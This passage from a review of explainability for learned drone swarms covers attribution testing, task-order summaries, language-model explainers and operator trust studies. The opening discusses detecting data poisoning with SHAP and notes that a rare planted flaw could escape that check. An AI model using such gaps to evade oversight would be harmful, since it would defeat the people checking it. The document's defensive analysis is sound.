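The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the poison had no effect on the SHAP values. Asadi and colleagues write in their abstract that inefficient strategies can be identified when more than 10% of the data is poisoned. But at 20%, chance alone would produce such a difference about a quarter of the time, so this test detected the poisoning only at 30% and 40%. An attacker who controls 30% of the training data is unusually powerful.

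The method also needs a model known to be clean. With such a model and a set of correct answers, a developer could have noticed the fall in accuracy without SHAP. SHAP would be more useful where correct answers are unavailable. Even then, two clean models trained separately may have somewhat different SHAP values, and the study does not report how much they differ. The SHAP values also describe the random forest that predicts the groups, not how the drones form them. A planted flaw that appears only in one rare situation could leave the values for 100 ordinary samples almost unchanged.

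### How to test whether an attribution is right

The most direct way to test an attribution is to change what it marks as important and see whether the policy responds as predicted. Researchers seldom did this, according to Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about trained agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three had further experimental support.

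Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims. In the video game Breakout, a player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and can gain points quickly by opening a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways. The highlight grew stronger or weaker depending on the direction of the move, which showed that it relied heavily on the tunnel's position.

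In another game, Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers altered the score in four ways, and the agent's performance fell by different amounts while the maps stayed much the same. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but do not reliably show what causes it.

Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game instead of painting over pixels, because painted-over images may be unlike anything the network has learned to handle. A drone tester can do the same in a simulator. If an attribution suggests that drone 4 turned because neighbour 3 was closing fast, the tester can rerun the encounter with a slower neighbour 3. If drone 4 still turns, the attribution may be wrong, or drone 4 may have had a second reason that was enough on its own to make it turn. The tester would have to remove both possible reasons to find out.

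Later tests have mostly supported the warning. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values with the effects of directly changing 116 internal features of a language model. The correlation for how much each feature mattered was 0.26 with a linear classifier and 0.28 with a small neural network. SHAP did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down, although the linear classifier's own weights did so fairly well, with a correlation of 0.41. The study did not test drone policies, but an attribution that is unreliable about direction would be of little use in a collision inquiry, where an engineer needs to know whether a shorter distance makes the drone brake or accelerate.

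A tester can also replace the network's trained weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned, so if the attribution barely changes, it did not reflect that learning. A method can pass this check and still be wrong, but failing it is a good reason to reject the method. Sarpong and Commey list failures of such sanity checks among the common problems with attribution.

Attribution methods are easy to compare, but the results are harder to interpret. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements together, so some disagreement is unavoidable. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because methods that fill in missing inputs in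 the same unrealistic way can make the same mistake.

The remaining test is to plant a cause and see whether the method finds it. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) explain in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that simple models with known mechanisms give an explanation method little to get wrong, while nobody can check an explanation of a large network, whose mechanism is unknown. They rebuilt an Atari games console in a form that gradient methods can analyse, and it matched an established emulator exactly on all 64 supported games. Researchers can now compare an attribution with a complex but fully known mechanism. However, the mechanism is the console, not a trained player, and Maier and colleagues have not yet ranked attribution methods on it.

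Other researchers test explanations on policies trained to have a known preference. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes three policies for a survival game, trained to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid attacking monsters. A good explanation should reveal which preference a policy has. The benchmark checks this by having a language model use the explanation to predict the policy's decision in a new situation.

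*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on the game Space Invaders, in which the agent could not see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified this flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw altered game scenes that would have changed the agent's action. This is encouraging for explanations that show what would change a decision, but it does not validate saliency maps or SHAP.

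Rachum and colleagues plan a broader comparison of explanation methods, which has no results yet. They will damage trained agents in known ways, for example by making a temperature sensor read 5°C too high, and measure how well a coding agent can repair them with each method and with no explanation. In two studies of language models that they cite, most or all of the explanation methods failed to beat a no-explanation baseline.

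A swarm developer could test an explanation method with little effort by training a policy that never receives messages from one neighbour. If the method still attributes decisions to that neighbour's messages, it has failed. A second policy could have a known blind spot on the drone's left side, which the method should find without any prior information about its location.

### When an attribution can serve as evidence

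These results suggest what an attribution about a learned swarm must pass before it supports a safety claim:

- It describes the network that will fly, and the analyst has stated what replaces a missing input or drone.
- It leads to a prediction that could fail, including a direction, such as "drone 4 will turn later if neighbour 3 slows down".
- The prediction holds when testers make physically possible changes, in situations that the analyst did not use to form it. These must include close encounters.
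- The attribution changes when testers randomise the network, and the same method finds causes planted in similar policies.
- It predicts the policy's responses better than a simple guess, such as "the nearest neighbour matters most".
- If it ranks drones by importance, the tests include realistic faults and the loss of several drones together.

When an attribution passes its tests, much of the evidence comes from the tests themselves. Suppose testers slow neighbour 3 in 1,000 randomly chosen encounters and drone 4 delays its turn every time. By the 3/*n* rule, exceptions should occur in no more than about 0.3% of such encounters. That would be useful evidence about how the policy responds to a closing neighbour, even if the original attribution had been a lucky guess. The attribution helped testers choose which of dozens of inputs to test, in this case the neighbour's speed.

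## Summaries of swarm behaviour and answers to operators' questions

Attribution can link drone 4's turn to neighbour 3's speed, but an operator who supervises six drones is more likely to ask what the group is doing. In a survey published in 2023, 26 swarm experts considered what people would want explained in a rescue scenario. They most often raised consensus, path planning and communication.

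### Agreement between drones

An operator can ask how many drones in a swarm agree, and on what, a question that has no counterpart for a single robot. A lone drone may be unsure whether a shape on the hillside is a hiker, but it has one policy and takes one action. Each drone in a swarm of six can have a different estimate of where the hiker is, and the majority view can change within seconds as messages spread. The operator may want to wait if four drones favour the ridge and two favour the gully, but send the rescue team if all six favour the ridge.

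If engineers wrote a voting rule for the swarm, the software can count the votes, but a learned swarm may not have any. When four drones fly to the ridge and two to the gully, they may have different estimates of where the hiker is, or they may be dividing up the search. To tell the operator whether the drones agree, engineers have to define agreement and find something in the network that measures it. The reward estimates that Gross and colleagues compared are a candidate, but drones can have the same reward estimate and different estimates of the hiker's position.

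### From separate records to one diagram

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) addresses the narrower question of which agents complete which tasks, and in what order. The method starts with each agent's record of its observations, actions and rewards. Software finds the points where the agent completed a task and reduces the record to an ordered list of those tasks. The agents have no common clock, so the software can't merge the lists by time.

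Suppose three drones on a rescue mission produce these lists:

| Drone | Completed tasks, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search the ridge; deliver the first-aid kit |
| 2 | Deliver the first-aid kit; light the landing site |
| 3 | Search the ridge; photograph the track; light the landing site |

Drones 1 and 3 search the ridge together, 1 and 2 carry the kit, and 2 and 3 light the landing site. The algorithm goes through each drone's task list in turn. It creates a node for each new task, or adds the drone to the existing node if the task already has one, and draws an arrow from each task to the next on the list. The result is a Hasse diagram, which shows which tasks come before others and leaves the remaining pairs unordered.

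In this example, arrows run from the ridge search to the delivery and to the photographs, and from each of those to the landing site. The diagram places the ridge search before drone 2's first task, even though drone 2 took no part in the search, because drone 1 took part in both. The lists don't show whether the delivery or the photographs came first. If a fourth drone had gone straight from the ridge to the landing site, the algorithm would have removed the direct arrow from the search to the landing site as redundant.

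Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram contains every agent's list in full and never contradicts any of them. The proof covers the record of a single run and assumes that agents finish a joint task at the same moment. Real drones usually receive no reward in flight, so a developer would need another way to detect completed tasks, and any detection errors would carry over into the diagram.

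In a simulated search and rescue with nine agents and seven tasks, each Hasse diagram covered one run and had 8 nodes, including a starting node. The comparison method, which draws a separate flowchart for every agent, needed 534 nodes to cover 100 runs. Hasse diagrams for 100 runs would contain 800 nodes in total.

This matters because all 100 runs produced different diagrams. Boggess and colleagues point out that the diagrams had only six different arrow counts, but two diagrams with the same number of arrows can describe quite different missions. Their interface shows users the three most frequent plans, which here would represent only 3 of the 100 runs.

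### Answers to "when", "why not" and "what"

To answer questions, the software simulates many runs and compares their diagrams. Suppose the operator asks when drones 1 and 2 deliver the kit. The software finds the delivery in each diagram and follows the arrows forwards and backwards. If it can't reach a task this way, such as photographing the track, it treats that task as uncertain, because the task may have come before or after the delivery.

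Next, it describes each node by a list of true-or-false conditions, such as "the ridge has been searched", and counts uncertain ones as true to avoid missing a possible requirement. The standard Quine–McCluskey algorithm then looks for the shortest logical formula that separates the nodes where drones 1 and 2 deliver the kit from all the others. A template turns the formula into a sentence, using "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones. In the example, the answer would read roughly: "Drones 1 and 2 must both take part, and the ridge must be searched. The track may need to be photographed."

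An operator asks a "why not" question by describing a situation in which the drones did not do the task. The software then looks for what that situation lacked compared with the successful runs. For example, if the operator asks why drones 1 and 2 don't deliver the kit when only the ridge has been searched, the software answers that the track may need to be photographed.

A "what" question asks what happens next. For example, the answer might be that after the delivery, the drones light the landing site and may also photograph the track. The software lists lighting the site as certain because an arrow leads to that task from the delivery node, and photographing the track as possible because that task has no fixed order relative to the delivery.

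### What the users could do with the explanations

Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people recruited through university mailing lists, with an average age of about 23. Each person used both the new summaries and the flowcharts, in random order, and answered six questions with each. The questions were about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. Participants saw a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of ordering rules derived from the Hasse diagrams, rather than the diagrams themselves.

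People averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts, probably because the flowcharts don't show cooperation and people had to work it out by comparing different agents' charts.

The participants' opinions hardly differed, even though they gave them after learning their scores, so a developer who relied on ratings alone would have missed most of the benefit. On seven rating scales, including understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness, the new summaries did better only on completeness, with a *p*-value of about 0.04. If the seven scales were independent, at least one would show such a difference by chance about a quarter of the time. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the flowcharts because the format was familiar.

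In the second study, 21 people with an average age of 24 used answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions to predict the robots' behaviour in a rescue with four robots and four tasks. They did much better with the new answers than with the comparison method on all three kinds of question, and took no longer. This time, they rated the new answers higher on all seven scales.

Part of that advantage comes from the choice of questions. In one sample question, participants must select every task that could happen next, but the comparison method lists only the tasks that are certain to happen, so people who relied on it lacked information they needed. The study shows that people can understand and use "may" conditions. It is weaker evidence that the conditions describe the policy correctly, because the sample questions call for predictions "based on the explanation".

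### What the order of tasks leaves out

The method describes the order in which agents completed tasks, but not why the network chose that order. In the example, the drones may deliver the kit after searching the ridge because they found the hiker there, or because the ridge is closer to the launch site. Either reason would produce the same lists. A tester could distinguish them by moving the launch site in the simulator. Attribution methods also require this kind of intervention.

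The "why not" answer is particularly easy to misread. The photographs appear in it only because the records don't determine their order, and drone 3's camera work may have no influence on the delivery. If the real obstacle is drone 1's low battery, that can appear in the answer only if an engineer included battery level among the conditions. Engineers choose these conditions using their knowledge of the task, and they can't include everything, because in the worst case each extra condition roughly triples the work of finding the formula.

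The claim that something "must" happen also depends on the runs the software analysed. If the ridge search came first in all 100 runs, exceptions could still occur in up to about 3% of runs under the same conditions, according to the 3/*n* rule. The runs provide little evidence about other conditions.

In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 conditions, all of them uncertain. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to the robots working largely asynchronously. The diagrams had 20 nodes and 19 arrows, which means that separate sequences of tasks never joined at a shared task, so the software had little basis for ordering different robots' tasks. The answer accurately reflects the records, but an operator could hardly use it. The comparison method gave a longer answer that listed 267 conditions as certain, hiding the uncertainty.

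All the tests used grid worlds with at most nine agents, most of which could see only one cell in each direction. The method worked with policies from both centralised and decentralised training, but decentralised training failed to converge in the larger versions of two of the four environments. Real drones move continuously, and it is often unclear when a task such as "search the ridge" is complete.

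The method also leaves out much of what the swarm experts wanted explained. It shows which drones cooperated on a task, but not how many agreed beforehand, what messages they exchanged or why they took a particular path.

### A planning aid with readable rules

Another approach is to write the decision rules in words from the start. *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a planning aid for swarm operators at the German Aerospace Center. The aid uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, a battery at 70% might count as "sufficient" to degree 0.6 and as "limited" to degree 0.4.

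Experts write rules such as "if the risk level is high and the task priority is low, then postpone the current task". Suppose the risk counts as high to degree 0.8 and the priority as low to degree 0.6. Under a common convention, the rule's strength is the smaller of the two degrees, so it supports postponing the task with a strength of 0.6. The software combines the results of all the rules into one recommendation and explains it using the same rules.

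Reinforcement learning may adjust the numbers, such as where "high" risk begins or how much a rule counts, but not the rules themselves, so the explanation matches the decision by design.

The words may still drift from their ordinary meaning. If training shifted the boundary so that a battery at 30% counted as "sufficient", the rule would read the same, but an operator would misunderstand it. Özcan and colleagues recognise this danger and want to limit how far training can move the numbers. They also plan to reward the system for keeping its rules consistent.

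The planning aid is a proposal that the researchers had not yet tested in simulation or with operators. It also covers only task assignment. If a neural policy flies the drones, the rules could explain why drone 4 was assigned to search the gully, but not why it turned sharply on the way there.

In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) argue for a central command node in missions where failure would have very serious consequences. One of their reasons is that operators struggle to understand and influence the emergent behaviour of many decentralised drones in real time.

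They conclude that centralised designs with backup nodes and several communication paths do better on every measure, but their own comparison rates decentralised designs higher for fault tolerance and robust communication. The ratings are also only "high", "medium" or "low", and summarise trends in other studies.

### Explanations that appear without a question

Operators can only ask about events they have noticed. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) therefore presents an interface that displays explanations automatically. For example, when a drone flies lower and slower because it has detected mist, a short message beside its icon on the map gives both the action and the reason.

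These drones follow a written model that lists their possible states, such as searching or tracking, and the conditions for switching between them. The software can therefore read the reason for a change of state directly from the model. A learned policy has no such list, so the same interface would need another source of explanations, and those might not accurately reflect how the policy made its decisions.

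An explanation can be faithful to a drone's reason for acting even when that reason is false. In some of the test videos, a drone explained its actions by reporting mist in clear weather or by misidentifying an object as a person, and many viewers accepted the explanation.

The researchers showed 78 people without drone experience one 90-second video each. When two drones reacted to different events at the same time, 64% of viewers understood both reactions with brief explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. If the viewers were evenly divided among the five videos, that difference is only two or three people. But other results also suggest that viewers had too much to take in. In an earlier design exercise with detailed explanations, 83% of 26 students could not understand or check all the simultaneous events.

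Viewers correctly reported about four details on average, regardless of how many events took place, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend showing no more than four critical pieces of information. By that standard, many of Boggess and colleagues' generated answers are too long to use in flight. In the nine-agent rescue, a "when" answer contained 11 conditions. An answer that long might suit a planner before the mission or an investigator afterwards, who has time to read it.

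### Language models as explainers

Language models could shorten such answers and let operators ask questions in their own words. However, much recent work on swarms uses these models for other purposes. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) and *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), for example, describe systems that turn a person's instructions into actions by several drones.

*Language-Based Swarm Perception* (Kegeleirs, Garattoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to explanation. Its robots describe the people they see in plain words instead of lists of numbers, compare descriptions with each other and combine the matching ones into a summary. An operator can then ask the swarm about what it has seen. This could help establish what the drones agree on, but it covers their perception, not their decisions.

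A language model that explains a policy's decisions needs reliable information about the policy, or it may invent a plausible reason. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits a decision tree to the policy, finds the path that leads to the action in question and gives that path to the language model as text. This greatly reduced invented content compared with other ways of describing the situation. The explanation can still be wrong where the tree does not match the policy.

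*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a method in which a language model runs experiments to explain the behaviour of simulated cars, with up to five in a scene. When a user asks why a car changed lanes, the language model can remove another car from the simulation, add one, or make a car act differently, and see what changes. It does this for up to ten rounds and then writes an explanation. Unlike a record of task order, these experiments can test whether one vehicle's behaviour caused another's.

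The researchers tested five language models on ten driving scenes. A different language model judged the results. It compared each explanation with an expert's on a scale from 1 to 5, and used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. Each cell below gives the result for the language model alone, followed by the result with AXIS:

| Language model | Correctness | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
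|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without any explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions. AXIS therefore improved goal prediction in four of five cases, but explanations from two of the models made the judge worse at predicting the next action. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, in which case GPT-4.1's improvement from 59% to 73% amounts to three more correct answers.

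The correctness scores probably overstate how well the method works. AXIS writes an explanation after each round, and Gyevnár and colleagues report the one that the judge scored highest for preference and correctness, but a real user would not know which round to choose. No people judged the explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that language models have biases. For example, the judge marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances that a person might not want.

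AXIS did well when every car behaved sensibly, but often missed the cause when another car broke the rules or was hidden from view. The language models seemed to treat all drivers as rational, so they never tested a case where one was not. More recent models may do better. This weakness would be serious in a learned swarm, because operators most need explanations when a drone is faulty or out of sight. The simulated cars also used planning algorithms instead of learned policies, so the results do not show how well AXIS would explain a trained swarm.

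Lay raters judged answers written by language models to be more factually accurate than answers from fixed templates, but experts judged them to be less accurate. An operator who is not an expert on the policy may therefore prefer the less accurate answer. Developers can guard against this by checking each claim in an answer against the drones' records or a new simulation before the operator sees it, if there is time.

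## How explanations change operators' trust and decisions

An operator who gets an accurate explanation still has to decide whether to let the swarm continue. In Boggess and colleagues' studies, people answered more questions correctly with better summaries, but nobody had to overrule a robot. Researchers study that kind of decision in trust experiments, usually by having people work with an automated system whose advice is sometimes wrong.

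### Trust, reliance and four outcomes

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from a 2004 review by Lee and See. *Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022) quotes it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation or leaving a drone alone. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) describes a model in which trust grows as the automation appears to perform better, and operators intervene less as their trust grows. But an overloaded operator may rely on a swarm without trusting it, because they have no time to check.

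Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the swarm is in the situation at hand. A single decision can turn out in four ways:

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Swarm is right** | Correct acceptance | Disuse: the operator loses useful help |
| **Swarm is wrong** | Misuse: the error goes through | Correct rejection |

An operator who trusts the swarm more tends to accept more of its recommendations, both right and wrong, so increasing trust is not the aim. Suppose a swarm makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Without an explanation, an operator accepts 84% of the right ones and 31% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, the operator accepts 93% and 50%. The operator now makes about 89 correct decisions instead of 83, but accepts five wrong recommendations instead of about three. If a study reported only overall accuracy, the explanation would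 look like a success, even if one of the extra errors sent a drone towards a helicopter.

Researchers separate the two effects with signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the operator tells right from wrong, and *c* measures bias, with negative values meaning a tendency to agree. In the example, the explanation moves *c* from −0.25 to −0.74 but leaves *d′* at about 1.5, so the operator is more inclined to agree but no better at telling right from wrong.

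### A good record and visible reasons

Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, studied 32 people who worked with a simulated swarm under different levels of reliability and transparency. Transparency means showing operators the basis for what the system does or recommends. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, summarise what appears to be the same experiment. In their account, the swarm was 70% or 90% reliable, with or without transparency. Higher reliability and transparency each raised trust, and neither changed the effect of the other.

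People with more trust relied on the swarm more and responded faster, whether their trust came from reliability or transparency. But trust based on reliability was associated with fewer correct rejections of the swarm's errors, while trust based on transparency was associated with more. The abstract gives the direction of these relationships but not their size, so it is unclear how many errors transparency would help an operator catch.

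In a later article, *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) write that reliability-based trust increased reliance compared with transparency-based trust. The original abstract links both to high reliance and does not rank them. The two accounts agree about correct rejections, although Eloy and colleagues describe an effect where the abstract reports a correlation.

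An operator can infer from a swarm's good record that its recommendations are usually right, but not which ones are wrong. Seeing the reasons for a recommendation can help the operator spot an error, such as the swarm mistaking a warm rock for a hiker.

In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (2020), Hussein and colleagues had 32 people supervise simulated drones that recommended whether to collect possible targets. When the recommendations were more reliable, people accepted more of the correct ones and rejected fewer of the incorrect ones. A statistical analysis suggested that this was partly because reliability raised trust. If the same 32 people took part in both studies, the two papers are not independent evidence.

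### Faster decisions without more trust

Gegoff and colleagues' own experiment was larger but did not involve a swarm. They asked 193 people, mostly students, to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. A program called the Recommender weighed travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, then proposed one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. Participants had up to 60 seconds to choose a plan and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

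All participants saw the Recommender's final scores. In the high-transparency condition, participants also saw which hazards it included and how much each one changed a score. The Recommender was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% for others.

| Average result | From medium to high transparency | From 65% to 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan accepted and information judged correctly | 88% → 94% | 88% → 93% |
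| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s → 13.5 s | 17.2 s → 14.3 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 → 53.0 | No significant change |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | No significant change | 2.30 → 3.14 |

Transparency therefore improved decisions without changing trust. A developer who measured only trust would have concluded that the extra information did nothing. Participants answered the trust questionnaire only once, at the end, so their answers could not show whether they trusted the Recommender less on the missions where it was wrong.

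Transparency helped most with disuse, the rejection of correct advice. With the less detailed display, people made poorer use of correct advice when the Recommender was less reliable, and the detailed display removed that difference. Transparency did not reduce misuse, the acceptance of wrong advice, when the Recommender was 90% reliable. People then rejected 65% of its wrong plans with the detailed display and 67% with the less detailed one. With the detailed display and 65% reliability, they rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the display less carefully when the Recommender was usually right, but they did not track where people looked. The misuse figures are rough because the 90% reliable version gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, and on some of those its plan was still right.

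### When explanations encourage agreement

The clearest case of explanations leading people to accept wrong advice is an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). More transparency made participants less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong.

Later experiments with the Recommender found a milder version of the problem. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested a version that was right 80% of the time in two experiments, the first with 73 students and the second with 88. In the first experiment, more transparency raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92%, but it moved the bias measure from −0.30 to −0.48 and did not significantly improve sensitivity.

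One research group pooled six of its own experiments. On average, transparency made decisions faster, lowered workload, raised trust and improved sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Sensitivity improved because operators accepted more right advice; they did not get significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. These results give developers little reason to count on explanations to prevent misuse, though they do not show that explanations generally cause it.

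Letting participants in the 2025 experiments choose when to see the detailed display did not make their decisions more accurate than a fixed display did. They asked for it on about 41% of missions, and 33 of the 161 participants never did. They asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. A swarm interface that explains only on request could also fail to improve decisions, because an operator who doesn't notice a problem has no reason to ask.

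Stating the system's confidence also had little overall effect. In the 2024 study, 131 students used a Recommender that was 75% reliable, and some of them saw whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice.

All these displays could reveal what the system had failed to consider, which explanations of a neural policy may not do. If the Recommender failed to account for a thunderstorm, the storm's symbol was missing from its graph, so an attentive person could find the mistake. A surrogate fitted to a neural network might list the storm as a reason even though it had no effect on the network's decision, giving the operator a convincing explanation for a wrong decision.

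### From advice on a screen to a swarm in flight

The Recommender required a response from participants, but a learned swarm usually acts without one. Its operator accepts a decision by not intervening, so misuse can mean failing to notice that there was a decision to make. The participants also compared only two vehicles at a time and had no other work. An operator of many drones has more to watch and probably less time to check each explanation, so explanations are unlikely to prevent misuse better in flight than they did in the laboratory.

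Operators may benefit more from detailed explanations after practice. In the second 2025 experiment, the detailed display had no measurable benefit in the first 50 missions. In the last 50, people who had it accepted more correct advice and decided faster than people with the simpler display. A short trial with beginners could therefore underestimate how much an explanation would help trained crews.

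Operators may also have less independent information than participants in experiments do. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, 118 people judged a simulated security robot's threat reports in city scenes, and their trust depended on whether each report fitted the danger signs they could see. The operator of a search swarm may be behind a ridge and able to see the scene only through the drones. If the drones misidentify something in their camera data, an explanation based on the same data may repeat the mistake.

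### What fire crews and other users asked for

*Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* (Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues, 2020) reports focus groups and interviews with 37 potential users of robot swarms, including bridge inspectors, people who manage stored goods, and 23 people from three fire and rescue services in Britain and Spain. The participants discussed imagined scenarios, so their answers show what they wanted from a swarm but not what would improve their decisions.

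The fire crews wanted the swarm to store its data with timestamps for their internal investigations. The researchers interpreted accountability to mean that the swarm should also be "able to be queried" and give an understandable answer. During an incident, the crews wanted information that was clear, relevant and already processed. Most preferred semi-autonomous robots. They were willing to let robots gather information but wary of letting them make decisions, because a robot could, for example, open a window and feed the fire with air.

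Other users had different reasons for caution. A large retailer rejected the proposed storage swarm, partly because its staff would not always know where information and behaviour were coming from. Bridge inspectors feared that a swarm would flag more possible defects than they had time to check. Explaining each possible defect in detail might help them set priorities, but it would also give them more to read.

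These answers support giving brief explanations during the mission and keeping a full record for afterwards. Eloy and colleagues report similar advice from the researcher Miller. Brief explanations need not be a burden, since in Eloy and colleagues' own experiment, with 19 teams of two people and an artificial agent, the agent's explanations did not affect mental demand.

### How many drones one person can supervise

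There is no fixed maximum number of drones per operator, because the workload depends on how often the swarm needs a decision. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), one person supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones each. Each group searched for the best target and chose its next base when about 60 of its drones supported the same option. The person influenced these choices, two per group, but did not steer individual drones.

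Roundtree and colleagues compared a display of every drone with an abstract display of each group. The abstract display led to better joint performance and reduced the differences between operators with different abilities. They also cite a task with obstacles in which abstract displays did worse. A group symbol can hide a single drone heading for an obstacle, so an operator who relies on it needs a separate warning.

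Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, asked 31 people to use a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots past hazards. In 94% of tasks, more than half the robots were still working at the end, and in about 67%, more than half reached the target. The study compared types of hazard, not interfaces, so it shows that people could do the task but not how much the design helped.

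The time an explanation takes matters more as requests become frequent. Suppose each of six drones needs a decision every two minutes on average, which makes 180 decisions an hour. At 18.0 seconds each, the operator is busy for 54 minutes of the hour. At 13.5 seconds, the figure is 40.5 minutes. If requests arrive at random and decisions vary widely in length, the average wait before the operator turns to a request is

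$$W = \frac{s\,\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where *s* is the average decision time and ρ the share of time the operator is busy. The wait falls from 162 seconds to 28. But if reading an explanation lengthened the 18-second decision by two seconds, the operator would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing. The laboratory times come from a different task, but they show how a few seconds per decision can determine whether six drones are manageable.

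*The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2023) cites earlier research which found that people perform worse when their workload is very low, as well as when it is very high. For example, an operator who has watched a swarm fly safely for three hours may react slowly to its first mistake.

### When an explanation comes too late

An operator can prevent harm only if there is time to notice the problem, read the explanation, decide, send a command and have the swarm carry it out. The faster group in Gegoff and colleagues' study needed 13.5 seconds for the decision alone, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 135 metres in that time. Explanations can help an operator choose a search area or end a mission, but a runtime monitor has to prevent most collisions.

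Showing operators what will happen next can help offset a communication delay. Roundtree and colleagues describe an experiment in which a display predicted each robot's position 20 seconds ahead. Operators who had this display and a delayed connection did as well as operators with no delay. People may also act faster on a simple signal than on a sentence. Eloy and colleagues cite a driving study by Kunze and colleagues, who used a simulated heartbeat to show how certain an automated car was. Drivers with this display took control with more time left before a collision.

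An operator can also step in too early. A swarm needs time to settle after each command, and a second command during that period may disrupt a manoeuvre that was about to succeed. An explanation such as "the group has split to pass an obstacle and should rejoin in 15 seconds" could prevent an unnecessary override if the prediction is right.

### What a trust study must measure

Civil and military rules often require human oversight, and approval of a swarm may depend on a person catching its errors. The most important figure is then the share of dangerous errors that operators stop in time. With the detailed display and the more reliable Recommender, people rejected 65% of wrong plans. Suppose a swarm would lose control once in 100 flight hours without intervention, and its operator prevented the same share of these events. The swarm would then lose control about once in 286 hours. To reach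 the one in 1,000 hours that EASA expects at SORA's level III, the operator would have to prevent 90%.

A trust study should therefore report all four outcomes in the table separately, along with the time from the first sign of trouble to an effective command. It should record what operators do as well as what they say. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a task in which people could accept a system's reading of satellite data or review the data first. Their choice shows whether they checked the system's reading, which a trust rating cannot show. Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, treat perceptions of a swarm, intentions to rely on it and actual reliance as separate outcomes.

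Questionnaires can still help explain operators' behaviour. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) presents a 26-item scale of perceived transparency, developed with 1,223 participants and kept distinct from trust. The scale measures whether people feel they understand a robot, so researchers would also have to test whether the explanation is faithful and whether people can predict what the robot will do.

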